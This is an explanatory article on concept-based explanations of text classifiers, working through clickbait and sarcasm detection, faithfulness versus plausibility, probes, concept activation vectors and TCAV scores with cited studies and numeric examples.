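# Explaining text classifiers through human-understandable linguistic features

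## What does it mean to explain a text classifier through linguistic features?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online platforms use them to catch abuse or clickbait (headlines written to lure people into clicking). Most of these models are neural networks, which convert the text into long lists of numbers and use those numbers to choose a label. A moderator who has to defend the decision, or a journalist whose headline has disappeared from a feed, can't interpret these numbers, so explanation methods aim to explain the decision in terms they can understand.

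One family of methods describes a classifier's decision through linguistic features, named properties of a text that a reader can recognise, such as sarcasm, second-person address or exaggeration. Many researchers call these properties "concepts". *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) defines concept-based explanation as measuring how much such properties influence a model's predictions. It contrasts this with explanations that score individual words, which researchers have studied far more.

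### From headline to label

Suppose a classifier labels headlines "clickbait" or "not clickbait", and it receives the invented headline "Doctors are stunned by this one kitchen habit". It first splits the headline into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the eight words is one token, but a rarer word would be split into several. BERT, a language model from 2018 on which many classifiers still build, then gives each token a list of 768 numbers. Each layer of the network updates these lists with information from the other tokens, so the numbers for "this" come to depend on "kitchen habit". The network then condenses the lists into a single list, h, for the whole headline. A list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a text at some layer inside a model is called a representation. *ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real headline classifier that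 works roughly this way but also uses counts of pronouns, punctuation marks and similar features.

The last step is short. For each label the classifier holds 768 weights. It multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the products (most models also add a constant):

ℓ = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₇₆₈w₇₆₈

The sum ℓ is the logit, the raw score for that label. Suppose the headline gets 2.1 for "clickbait" and −0.7 for "not clickbait". With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Here the difference is 2.8, so the probability of "clickbait" is 1/(1 + e^−2.8), or about 0.94, and the classifier outputs that label.

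That is a complete account of the decision, but it explains nothing to a reader because the 768 positions have no names. We can't simply name them one by one, either. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that networks tend to spread one property over many internal units, and that a single unit often responds to inputs with nothing obvious in common.

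### Two explanations of the same decision

The usual remedy is token attribution, which gives every token a score for its influence on the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several ways to compute the scores. The easiest to follow is deletion: take out "stunned", run the classifier again, and see what happens to the gap between the logits. If it shrinks from 2.8 to 1.6, "stunned" scores 1.2. After eight such runs a program might display the result like this:

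> Doctors are **stunned** by **this one** kitchen habit

An explanation through linguistic features could instead read:

> Withholds the key fact; exaggerates.

Highlighting a word doesn't show which of its properties mattered to the classifier. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, illustrate the problem with "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. In the headline, "this" might matter because it is a very common word, because it sounds chatty, or because it points to something the headline never names, a device known as forward reference. The highlighting looks the same in all three cases, but the feature "withholds the key fact" identifies the third.

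The statement also covers what the text leaves out. Much of the bait lies in the missing name of the habit, but token attribution can only score words that are present. Sun describes refinements that score pairs of words or phrases. These help where an effect comes from a combination, perhaps "doctors" together with "stunned", but they can't highlight a missing fact either. Long documents pose a more practical difficulty. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, observe that people grasp a highlighted region of a photograph at once, whereas scores on every token of a long text overwhelm them.

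Explaining a classifier through a feature such as exaggeration requires assumptions that highlighting words does not. Somebody must be able to tell whether a headline exaggerates, and readers must understand "exaggeration" as the people who measured it did. The list of candidate features must include the one that mattered, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that a fixed list can miss features a model has learned for itself. The classifier must also respond to exaggeration itself rather than to words that usually appear with it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

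### Features to count and features to judge

Some linguistic features lie on the surface of a text. Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026), in *Click it or Leave it*, list 25 measures for headlines, most of which a short program can compute, such as the number of second-person pronouns or the share of superlatives. Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, work at a different level, with a catalogue of ten persuasive tactics. Applied to the kitchen headline, a selection from the two lists gives this:

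| Linguistic feature | How to establish it | Kitchen headline |
|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | Count | 0 |
| Bait punctuation (!, ?, # and similar) | Count | 0 |
| Superlatives | Count, with a grammatical tagger | 0 |
| Curiosity gap | Judge | Yes, the habit stays secret |
| Ambiguous reference | Judge | Yes, "this one kitchen habit" |
| Exaggeration | Judge, ideally with the article at hand | Probably |

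All three counts are zero for the headline, although few readers would hesitate to classify it. These cues alone would explain almost nothing about its classification.

Counts are repeatable, since two people running the same program get the same answer. Judgements are less reliable. Whether "stunned" exaggerates depends on how the doctors reacted, which can't be determined from the headline alone. Sarcasm is even harder to judge, because "What a brilliant idea" can be praise or ridicule. Forward reference falls between counts and judgements. A program can find many cases by searching for "this" before a noun, but it would also flag "Parliament votes on this year's budget", which doesn't withhold any information.

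### One decision or the whole model

"Withholds the key fact; exaggerates" is a local explanation because it concerns one decision about one text. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the texts it is meant to handle, for instance "exaggeration raises the probability of clickbait by 15 percentage points on average". That average could be correct even if exaggeration made no difference to the kitchen headline.

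Chawla and colleagues offer both kinds of explanation for their classifier. For single headlines they used LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Second-person pronouns, adverbs and stopwords (very common words such as "if" and "a") pushed the classifier towards labelling "18 Things You'll Only Know If You're Not A Morning Person" as clickbait. For the model as a whole, they shuffled the values of one feature among all the headlines and measured how much worse the classifier did. Shuffling question marks, exclamation marks, pronouns or headline length lowered F1 the most, by more than 0.09. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The Morning Person headline contains no question marks or exclamation marks, so its author would learn little from hearing that the model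 depends heavily on them.

Whether people need an explanation of one prediction or of the model's general behaviour depends on their role. Calderon and Reichart expect physicians and end users to want the reasons for a particular case, and scientists and business managers to want the general pattern. Research has leaned towards local explanations, which justify individual predictions. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) covers 50 papers, 46 of which gave local explanations, partly because the survey concentrated on such work. Linguistic features make it easier to move between the two levels. Few headlines contain the word "stunned", so its average score describes only a small part of the model's behaviour, but thousands of headlines exaggerate, so an average score for exaggeration is informative.

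### How researchers arrive at such an explanation

There are four main routes.

- Researchers can measure features in the text, by counting or by asking annotators, and work out how the classifier's output varies with them.
- They can locate a feature inside a trained model, for example by computing a direction that separates the representations of texts with the feature from those without it (a concept activation vector).
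- They can build a classifier that has to decide through a layer of named features, called a concept bottleneck.
- They can break the representations up into units first, often with a network called a sparse autoencoder, and name each unit afterwards from the texts that activate it.

The last of these can produce features that nobody would have listed. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one unit in a detector of machine-written text responds to headings typical of wiki articles, such as "See also" and "References". A language model named the unit, which contributes −0.48 to the detector's logit on average. Yu and colleagues use a related method based on clusters of word representations. They find the cluster nearest to each influential word in a text and have a language model describe it.

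A direction or unit can match a feature without the classifier relying on it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this point about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a feature from a model's representations. A successful probe shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must also verify claims that a model is interpretable by design. This includes bottleneck models, even though they look safer because the named features are built into them.

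### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that much earlier work had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people.

Suppose the classifier learned from data in which the phrase "this one" appeared almost only in clickbait, and that it now relies on that phrase alone. It would flag "Flood spares this one bridge, the Old Mill crossing", which withholds nothing, and pass "Doctors are stunned by a certain kitchen habit", which is as much clickbait as the original. The explanation "withholds the key fact; exaggerates" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while "contains the phrase 'this one'" would be faithful, though most people would think it a weak reason. Such shortcuts are a realistic worry. The largest dataset behind ClickGuard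 drew its 32,000 headlines from outlets as different as BuzzFeed and Wikinews, so a classifier could earn part of its accuracy by recognising house style.

Explanations through linguistic features are especially likely to sound right without describing what the classifier computed. When Michaluk and colleagues asked language models to label headlines, their instructions defined clickbait partly by exaggeration and the omission of key facts. An explanation such as "Withholds the key fact; exaggerates" therefore nearly repeats the definition of the label, and it will sound right for nearly any clickbait headline, whatever the classifier computed. The risk is greater when a language model writes the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human feedback may conflict with faithful self-explanation, and Nofar and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons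 for calling a headline clickbait can be plausible but wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it looks right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs. They ask instead for a measure of how faithful an explanation is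 for a given model and given texts.

According to Sun's review, researchers still have only indirect tests. The two standard tests for highlighted words are to delete them and see whether the model's confidence drops, or to keep only them and see whether the prediction stays the same. Neither is easy to apply to "withholds the key fact", because there is nothing to delete. A tester has to write a counterfactual headline that changes that one feature and keeps the rest as close as possible to the original, such as "Doctors are stunned by people who rinse raw chicken". If the clickbait logit hardly changes, the explanation was probably wrong about this decision. If the logit falls, the explanation may be right, but the rewrite also removed the words "this one", and a classifier that had learned only that phrase would have produced the same drop.

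## Which cues mark clickbait and sarcasm, and can a classifier be built on them?

An outsider who tests a finished classifier with rewritten headlines has to guess which properties it responds to. Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by giving the classifier only measurements of named features, so that anyone can trace a decision back to its inputs. This works only if a program can measure the features and they distinguish one label from the other. Simple counts meet both conditions fairly well for clickbait, but not for sarcasm.

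### From impressions to counts

People tend to recognise clickbait by its effect on them. In *How learners produce data from text in classifying clickbait* (Horton, Chao and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of undergraduates sorted headlines and explained their choices. At first the students mostly described a headline's purpose or the impression it made, with words such as "gimmicky" and "exciting". The interviewers then asked them for sorting instructions for new employees, and finally for features that a computer could detect. Horton and colleagues expected the students to turn their impressions into features that could be counted, such as superlatives for extreme claims or question marks for curiosity.

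The sign and the impression can come apart. "Will the bridge reopen on Monday?" has a question mark but is hardly a tease, and many teasing headlines ask nothing. Researchers therefore collect many weak signs. Second-person pronouns, superlatives and bait punctuation are all absent from "Doctors are stunned by this one kitchen habit", but Michaluk and colleagues also define measures such as these:

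| Cue | How a program computes it | Kitchen headline |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count characters and words | 45 characters, 8 words |
| Stopwords | Share of words on a fixed list | At least 3 of 8 |
| Numbers | Count numbers | 0 or 1, depending on "one" |
| Speculation | Count "may", "might", "possibly" and so on | 0 |
| Bait phrases | Count matches with a list ("hilarious", "tweets") | Depends on the list |
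| Sentiment | Score the text with a standard sentiment tool | Depends on the tool |
| Lexical variety | Distinct words divided by all words | 1.0 |
| Reading ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word | 82.4 |
| Match with the article | Compare word vectors of headline and article | Needs the article |

Michaluk and colleagues also combine some of these counts into a score they call curiosity:

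curiosity = √((second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait phrases) / 4)

The fraction is capped at 1. "18 Things You'll Only Know If You're Not A Morning Person" contains "you" twice, so it scores at least √(2/4), or 0.71. The kitchen headline scores zero unless one of its words is on the list of bait phrases, even though its whole appeal is curiosity.

Clickbait also differs from other headlines in its grammar. *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek et al., 2025) studied 2,907 headlines from Croatian news outlets. It first scored individual words by their influence on a classifier, but seemingly random words scored high. Parts of speech showed a clearer pattern. Determiners (words such as "this" and "every") were 2.32 times as frequent in clickbait as in other headlines, and pronouns 1.90 times. Proper nouns were 1.54 times as frequent in the other headlines. Forward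 reference would produce this pattern, since a clickbait headline has "this actress" where a news headline would have her name.

### One headline through a small model

Logistic regression is among the simplest classifiers that can use such measurements. It computes the same kind of weighted sum as the last step of a neural classifier, but over named measurements. It then converts this sum, the logit ℓ, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). Training sets the weights so that the probabilities fit the labelled headlines as closely as possible. The weights below are invented, but the first two headlines are real examples from Chawla and colleagues. The second is "200 People Missing as Ferry Sinks in Indonesia".

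| | Weight | Morning Person | Ferry | Kitchen habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Starts with a number | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Second-person pronouns | +1.1 each | +2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Proper nouns | −1.5 each | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | **2.4** | **−1.3** | **−1.0** |
| **Probability of clickbait** | | **0.92** | **0.21** | **0.27** |

The pronouns contribute most to the classification of the Morning Person headline. Without them, its logit would be 0.2 and its probability of being clickbait 0.55. The ferry headline also starts with a number, but "Indonesia" outweighs it. The weights explain the whole model as well as single decisions, because one more second-person pronoun multiplies the odds of clickbait by e^1.1, or about 3, in any headline.

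The model misses the kitchen headline. Its explanation is still perfectly faithful, because the model found none of its three cues and used only the constant. To catch this headline, it would need a feature such as "withholds the key fact". With a weight of 3.0, that feature would raise the logit to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88. But detecting it requires judgment rather than counting. If a language model makes that judgment, the final sum is still easy to follow, but the hardest part of the decision happens inside a model that nobody can interpret.

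### How much the cues achieve

Michaluk and colleagues compared several kinds of input on headlines from three public collections. The strongest single input was an embedding, a general-purpose language model's representation of a whole text.

| Input or model | F1 |
|---|---|
| 15 linguistic features only | 0.821 |
| Individual words and word pairs, weighted by rarity | 0.829 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, prompted with examples | 0.84 |
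| Public detector based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.864 |
| Embedding plus the 15 features | 0.909 |

A classifier that uses only fifteen numeric features per headline comes surprisingly close to much larger models. It is less clear how much these features add to an embedding. The combined model scored 4.5 points higher than the embedding-only model, but it also used a shorter embedding, with 1,000 numbers instead of 3,072. Testing the shorter embedding without the features would have separated the two effects.

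Adding named features to an embedding doesn't make the combined classifier transparent. Suppose the small logistic model also received an embedding that added 3.5 to the kitchen headline's logit. The probability would rise to 0.92, but every named feature would show a contribution of zero. An embedding can also encode pronouns and punctuation, so the weight on the pronoun count would capture only part of the influence of pronouns. Michaluk and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. They describe their predictions as transparent and well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. However, they report neither feature importances nor a calibration test, and they don't identify which 15 of the 25 measures the model uses.

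Chawla and colleagues also tested the two parts of their detector, ClickGuard, separately. On their largest dataset, the surface counts alone reached 88% accuracy, compared with 96.93% for the full system. BERT alone reached 63%, but this is a weak baseline because they had frozen its weights rather than training it for the task. Count-only models were also more sensitive to typos, deleted words and similar disturbances, which shifted their predictions by 0.42 to 0.48 on average, compared with less than 0.08 for the full system.

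ClickGuard's F1 fell when Chawla and colleagues shuffled features such as the number of question marks, which is the best evidence that the system uses these counts. BERT still received the original headline, including any question marks, so the system must have relied on the separate counts too. Part of the fall may come from mismatches between headline and count, though, since shuffling can pair a headline that has no question mark with a count of one.

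ClickGuard also has a weight, α, that balances its two branches for each headline. Chawla and colleagues interpret values above 0.65 as heavy reliance on the counts. But in their formula, α multiplies the BERT branch and 1 − α multiplies the count branch, so a high value should mean heavy reliance on the BERT branch. The count branch also receives BERT's summary of the headline, so even a correct reading of α would not cleanly separate the influence of named features from that of unnamed ones.

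### Naming the tactic

Nofar and colleagues address features that require judgment and that counts miss. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite real news headlines using one or more of their ten tactics, and they labelled each rewrite with the tactics they had requested. A headline about Meta's spending became "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?", labelled "curiosity gap". The headline also fits "provocative questions", another tactic on their list, so the labels show what GPT-4o was told to do rather than everything a reader would notice.

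A BERT classifier trained on ordinary headlines written by people and clickbait written by GPT-4o detected clickbait with an F1 of 0.91, while GPT-4o reached 0.43 even with examples in its prompt. A second BERT classifier then labels the tactics in the headline. Because the two classifiers are separate, these labels don't explain why the first one flagged the headline. The first classifier may even have learned to detect traces of machine writing instead of tactics, since only the clickbait was machine-written.

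Anđelić and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling real headlines published between 2000 and 2024 and having five people label each one. The annotators agreed only moderately. The best model, a BERT-style network trained on South Slavic languages, reached an F1 of 0.78. The researchers then tracked how confidently and consistently it predicted each headline's label during training, and compared this with the annotators' votes. The headlines that divided the annotators differed from those that were hard for the model. A reviewer who checks only headlines that people find borderline would therefore miss many that are hard for the model.

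Large language models made errors consistent with relying on surface cues. They labeled as clickbait a plain sports report that began with "Sensation:" and a report of soldiers' deaths in Iraq that contained a number. They missed a calm clickbait headline that translates as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which never identifies the man. Adding a list of clickbait features to a Croatian prompt raised the F1 of the small model Mistral 7B from 0.42 to 0.61, but lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 0.63 to 0.34. So an accurate list of cues doesn't necessarily help a model that has already learned its own criteria.

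### Why sarcasm resists cue lists

In sarcasm, the literal sentiment of a remark conflicts with what the speaker means. Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, give the example "Oh no, a rainy day again! This is great!" The word "great" is positive, but the speaker dislikes the rain. A farmer could say "This is great!" about the same weather after a drought and mean it. Counting the words in "This is great!" cannot distinguish the two uses. Token attribution has a similar weakness. Wen and Rezapour note that when sarcasm works through an analogy rather than emotional words, every word may get a similar score.

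Their detector explains its decisions through examples instead. It converts a comment into a representation, e, and compares it with 20 prototypes for each label. A prototype, p, is another point in the same space, which starts out as the centre of a cluster of training comments. Similarity shrinks as the distance between the two grows:

similarity ≈ exp(−‖e − p‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity shrinks. A final layer combines the similarities into a probability. To make a prototype readable, Wen and Rezapour display the training comment nearest to it. One test comment responded to a proposed cigarette ban with "yes, because drug prohibition always work so well". A nearby prototype was "Finally, a problem government can solve", posted under news that France might ban underweight models. Both comments mock government bans, but readers have to work that out for themselves.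 They also can't tell whether the classifier matched the comments because of their sarcasm or their shared topic.

The detector also represents the conflict in sentiment between a comment's sentiment words and the rest of its text. It compares each part with positive and negative prototypes. An existing sentiment model labels the sentiment words. In training, the rest of the comment gets the same label if the comment is sincere and the opposite label if it is sarcastic. Wen and Rezapour thus derive this "implicit" sentiment from the sarcasm label instead of measuring it independently, so an explanation such as "the implicit sentiment is negative" would partly repeat the verdict. Training the detector to predict the conflict raised F1 by 0.9 to 1.9 points on three datasets, to 98.4, 83.6 and 83.0. Wen and Rezapour acknowledge that they give no example of the sentiment prototypes explaining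 a decision.

### Turning the conflict into numbers

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, measure the conflict more directly. Their system, WM-SAR, uses separate prompts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to obtain the following scores:

- M, from −1 to 1, is the literal sentiment of the text.
- E, also from −1 to 1, is how people would normally evaluate the situation. The language model first has to imagine a plausible situation, because most of the texts come without one.
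- T, from 0 to 1, is how well the text fits a sarcastic intention.

A program then computes the discrepancy D = M − E and checks whether M and E have opposite signs, treating values within 0.05 of zero as neutral. If the rainy-day remark gets M = 0.8 and E = −0.5, D is 1.3 and the signs differ, as expected for sarcasm. Logistic regression combines the size of D, the sign check and T into a probability of sarcasm.

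WM-SAR averaged 75.0% accuracy on two sets of online debate comments and one of tweets. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 73.1% when asked directly, and took 0.9 seconds per text compared with WM-SAR's 7.7. WM-SAR also records its intermediate steps, which can help to locate an error. For example, it missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." It treated praise as the normal response to the publication, scoring both the literal sentiment and the expected evaluation at 0.8. The two scores did not conflict, so D was zero, and T was only 0.1.

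The logistic weights are hard to interpret because Inoshita and Mizuno expand the three input scores into 24 by adding squares, square roots, products and other combinations, 15 of which contain T. To find the effect of T, a reader would have to change it and recompute the whole sum. Two of the inputs, D − T and T − D, are the same quantity with opposite signs, so their weights carry only one piece of information, though Inoshita and Mizuno read the negative weight on the first and the positive weight on the second as a finding about sarcasm.

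Most of the largest weights belong to versions of T, and removing T hurt accuracy far more than removing D or the sign check. The average size of D was almost the same for texts that WM-SAR classified correctly (0.432) and incorrectly (0.439). The system therefore depends mainly on a language model's assessment of whether the speaker intends sarcasm, which is very close to the classification task itself. Readers can inspect the arithmetic, but the assessment behind T is as opaque as a direct answer from the language model would be.

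### Cues that belong to the dataset

A cue can predict a label in one collection of texts and fail in another. Numbers are a familiar sign of English clickbait, as in "32 Products Every Elephant Lover Needs In Their Home", but in the Croatian headlines they were 1.31 times as frequent outside clickbait as in it. Determiners marked clickbait in Croatian, but Chawla and colleagues found them more typical of ordinary headlines in one of their English datasets. A logistic model trained on one collection would give these cues the wrong sign in the other, and its explanations would still be clear when its predictions were wrong.

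Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how strongly misinformation detectors depend on such accidental correlations. They examined four properties that don't make a claim true or false: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and is often used to detect machine-written text. For each property, they built training data in which it correlated with the label, for example with mostly negative misinformation and mostly positive real news. They then reversed the pairing in the test data. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size.

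The detector DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 89.7% on a collection of Twitter threads after random training, but only 31.0% with sentiment reversed. Guessing between two labels would score about 50% on balanced data, so the lower score suggests that the detector relied on sentiment even when it pointed to the wrong label. Reversing perplexity on a collection of celebrity stories lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 25.6%. A detector of AI-written text that relies on perplexity could fail in the same way if its training data contained unusually predictable machine text. The effect varied by dataset. On one set of political news, reversing sentiment lowered accuracy only from 90.0% to 85.0%.

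Wan and colleagues also used a language model to plant cues in the texts. When they reversed planted differences in word choice, DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. Detectors trained on planted sentiment became up to 26.7% more accurate at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts, which suggests that they had learned to recognise sentiment instead of falsehood. A detector is unlikely to meet a complete reversal in ordinary use, but the reversal reveals a reliance on cues that would stay hidden if the cues in the test set happened to match the labels as they did in training.

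Rewriting every text before training and testing removed some of the planted cues. Paraphrasing raised DeBERTa's accuracy in the word-choice test to 56.9%, still far below the original 80.2%. The planted cues barely affected language models that classified the texts from a prompt alone, but these models were much less accurate from the start, at 53.9% and 58.8%.

### Clickbait as one credibility signal

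Clickbait can also be a feature for judging whether a news article is true. Journalists and fact-checkers consider many credibility signals, such as missing sources, insults or a misleading title. In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) had a version of the language model Llama 2 answer questions about 19 of these signals for each article. The clickbait question was about sensationalised or misleading headlines meant to attract clicks, and the model could answer yes, no or unsure. Their system, Pastel, then estimated a weight for each signal from the pattern of answers, without using any articles labelled true or false, and combined the signals into a verdict.

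Pastel averaged an F1 of 0.78 over four datasets, against 0.57 when the same language model judged directly whether an article contained misinformation. A RoBERTa classifier trained on labelled articles did better, at 0.89, when its training and test articles came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, RoBERTa averaged 0.46 and Pastel 0.75. Questions about sources and sensationalism evidently carry over from politics to celebrity gossip better than what RoBERTa learned from one dataset, although a language model has to answer those questions.

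Clickbait was significantly associated with misinformation in all four datasets, but removing it from Pastel lowered F1 by only 0.2% on average. The signals overlap, since a clickbait headline may also count as sensationalism or as a title that misrepresents the article, and the remaining signals can make up for the missing one. Removing the most influential signal, a lack of cited documents, lowered F1 by only 1.1%, and removing polarising language improved it by 0.6%. Because of this overlap, a long list of triggered signals may look like independent reasons when several describe the same property.

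Pastel's errors also show that these signals do not measure truth directly. Leite and colleagues report that the system missed about a third of the false articles. Those it caught triggered 7.57 signals on average, while those it missed triggered 0.91. Clickbait appeared in 29% of the first group and almost never in the second. A false story written soberly, with apparent sources and a headline that matches the text, gives such a system very little to detect.

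## How can a named feature be found inside a trained classifier?

Most text classifiers in use do not take measurements of named features as inputs. If a moderation model built on RoBERTa responds to insults or sarcasm, that response has to arise somewhere in its representations. Researchers can look for the feature without retraining the model or seeing its training data. They collect texts with the feature and texts without it, run them through the trained classifier, and compare the representations.

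### Training a probe

The simplest such comparison is a probe. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a clickbait classifier represents exaggeration. She labels a few hundred headlines as exaggerated or not, runs them through the classifier and saves each headline's representation r at one layer. Without changing the classifier's weights, she trains the probe, a separate logistic regression, to predict the labels from the saved vectors. Its logit is u·r + b, where the dot product u·r is the sum of the numbers in r weighted by those in u, and b is a constant. She then tests the probe on new headlines. If it gets 90% of them right where guessing would get 50%, the layer holds information about exaggeration that a weighted sum can extract.

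Probes can also have more than two labels. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe probes for properties such as the length or tense of a sentence. Some probes recover information missing from a model's own answers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested four language models on detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. Linear probes on the models' representations outscored the models' direct answers in all twelve comparisons.

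A successful probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the information. To study the information's influence, researchers turn the probe into a direction and measure how the output changes along it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does this for systems that grade second-language speech.

### Two ways to compute a direction

The points where u·r + b = 0 form a boundary between texts with the feature and texts without it. With two numbers per text, the boundary is a line, and with 768 it is a hyperplane. The vector u is perpendicular to this boundary (its "normal") and points towards the texts that have the feature. This normal is the original form of the concept activation vector, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. In their standard example, they test whether stripes matter when a network recognises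 a zebra.

In the other version, the analyst averages the representations of the texts that have the feature and usually subtracts the average of those that don't, which requires no separating boundary. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a language-model agent automates this by writing 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in a named feature, such as formality, and subtracting one side's average representation from the other's. The dot product of the resulting direction with a new text's representation is the text's score for the feature. Such pairs are easy to write when one word carries the feature, but harder for sarcasm, which often depends on the situation.

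In some conditions the two versions are almost the same. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ridge regression, which finds a linear separator while penalising large weights. When the two groups of examples are the same size and the penalty is strong, the separator's normal points in nearly the same direction as the difference between the groups' averages.

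### Measuring the effect on the logit

To test a direction v, split the classifier in two at the chosen layer. The first part, f, turns a text x into its representation f(x). The second part, h, turns that representation into the logit of one label. The gradient ∇h(f(x)) is a list of slopes that gives the rate at which the logit changes with each number in the representation. Its dot product with v is the directional derivative:

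S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the gradient for one text is (2, −1), and the vector for exaggeration is (0.6, 0.8). Then S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the representation a short distance of 0.1 along the vector would raise the logit by about 0.04. If the gradient for another text is (1, −1), then S(x) = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the same movement would lower the logit.

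The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of texts for which the directional derivative is positive:

TCAV score = number of texts with S(x) > 0 / number of texts

The score for these two texts is 0.5. A meaningless direction can also get a high score, so analysts compute many vectors from different sets of examples and use a statistical test to compare their scores with those of vectors made from random texts.

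The score also depends on where the analyst splits the classifier. If only a linear output layer remains after the split, then h(r) = w·r + c, with fixed weights w and a constant c. The gradient is w for every text, so S(x) = w·v is the same for every text and the TCAV score must be 0 or 1. For example, if w = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S(x) is always 0.4 and the TCAV score is 1. If v is instead (0.6, 1.4), S(x) is always −0.2 and the score is 0. S(x) can vary between texts, and the score can fall between 0 and 1, only if the remaining part of the network is nonlinear.

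The choice between a normal and a difference of averages can reverse the sign of S. For example, a layer's first number might be the amount of exaggeration plus an irrelevant quantity, such as the amount of celebrity news, and its second number might be the irrelevant quantity alone. Adding one unit of exaggeration then moves a headline by (1, 0). If celebrity news is equally common in both groups, the difference between their averages has the same direction. A good separator subtracts the second number from the first to remove the irrelevant part, so its normal is (1, −1). If the gradient of the clickbait logit is (1, 2), the difference of averages gives S = 1 and the normal gives S = 1 − 2 = −1. Adding exaggeration raises the logit, so the normal gives the wrong sign even though it separates the headlines perfectly.

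### Explicit and implicit abuse

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) applied the method to content moderation in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. Abuse detectors trained before the COVID-19 pandemic had to detect a new kind of anti-Asian abuse. Some of it was explicit, with profanity or insults recognisable without knowing about the pandemic. The rest was implicit, as in "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

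The main test case was the Wiki classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on about 44,000 Wikipedia comments. The test sets were two collections of tweets from the pandemic, CH and EA. In CH, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with only 8% of the abusive tweets checked in EA. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random abusive text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level. The Wiki classifier's AUC was 0.74 on CH and 0.64 on EA, and its F1 fell from 0.69 on CH to 0.27 on EA.

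To test whether explicitness could explain the difference, the researchers defined each feature by 100 example tweets. They computed 1,000 vectors per feature, each by averaging the representations of five randomly chosen examples, without subtracting anything. They measured the directional derivatives on 2,000 random tweets. The table gives the mean TCAV scores for the "abusive" label, for this classifier and a second one trained on EA.

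| Examples defining the feature | Wiki classifier | EA classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tweets about COVID-19, not hateful | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explicit anti-Asian abuse | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Implicit anti-Asian abuse, from EA | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Implicit anti-Asian abuse, from CH | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| General hate speech from before the pandemic | 0.75 | 0.00 |

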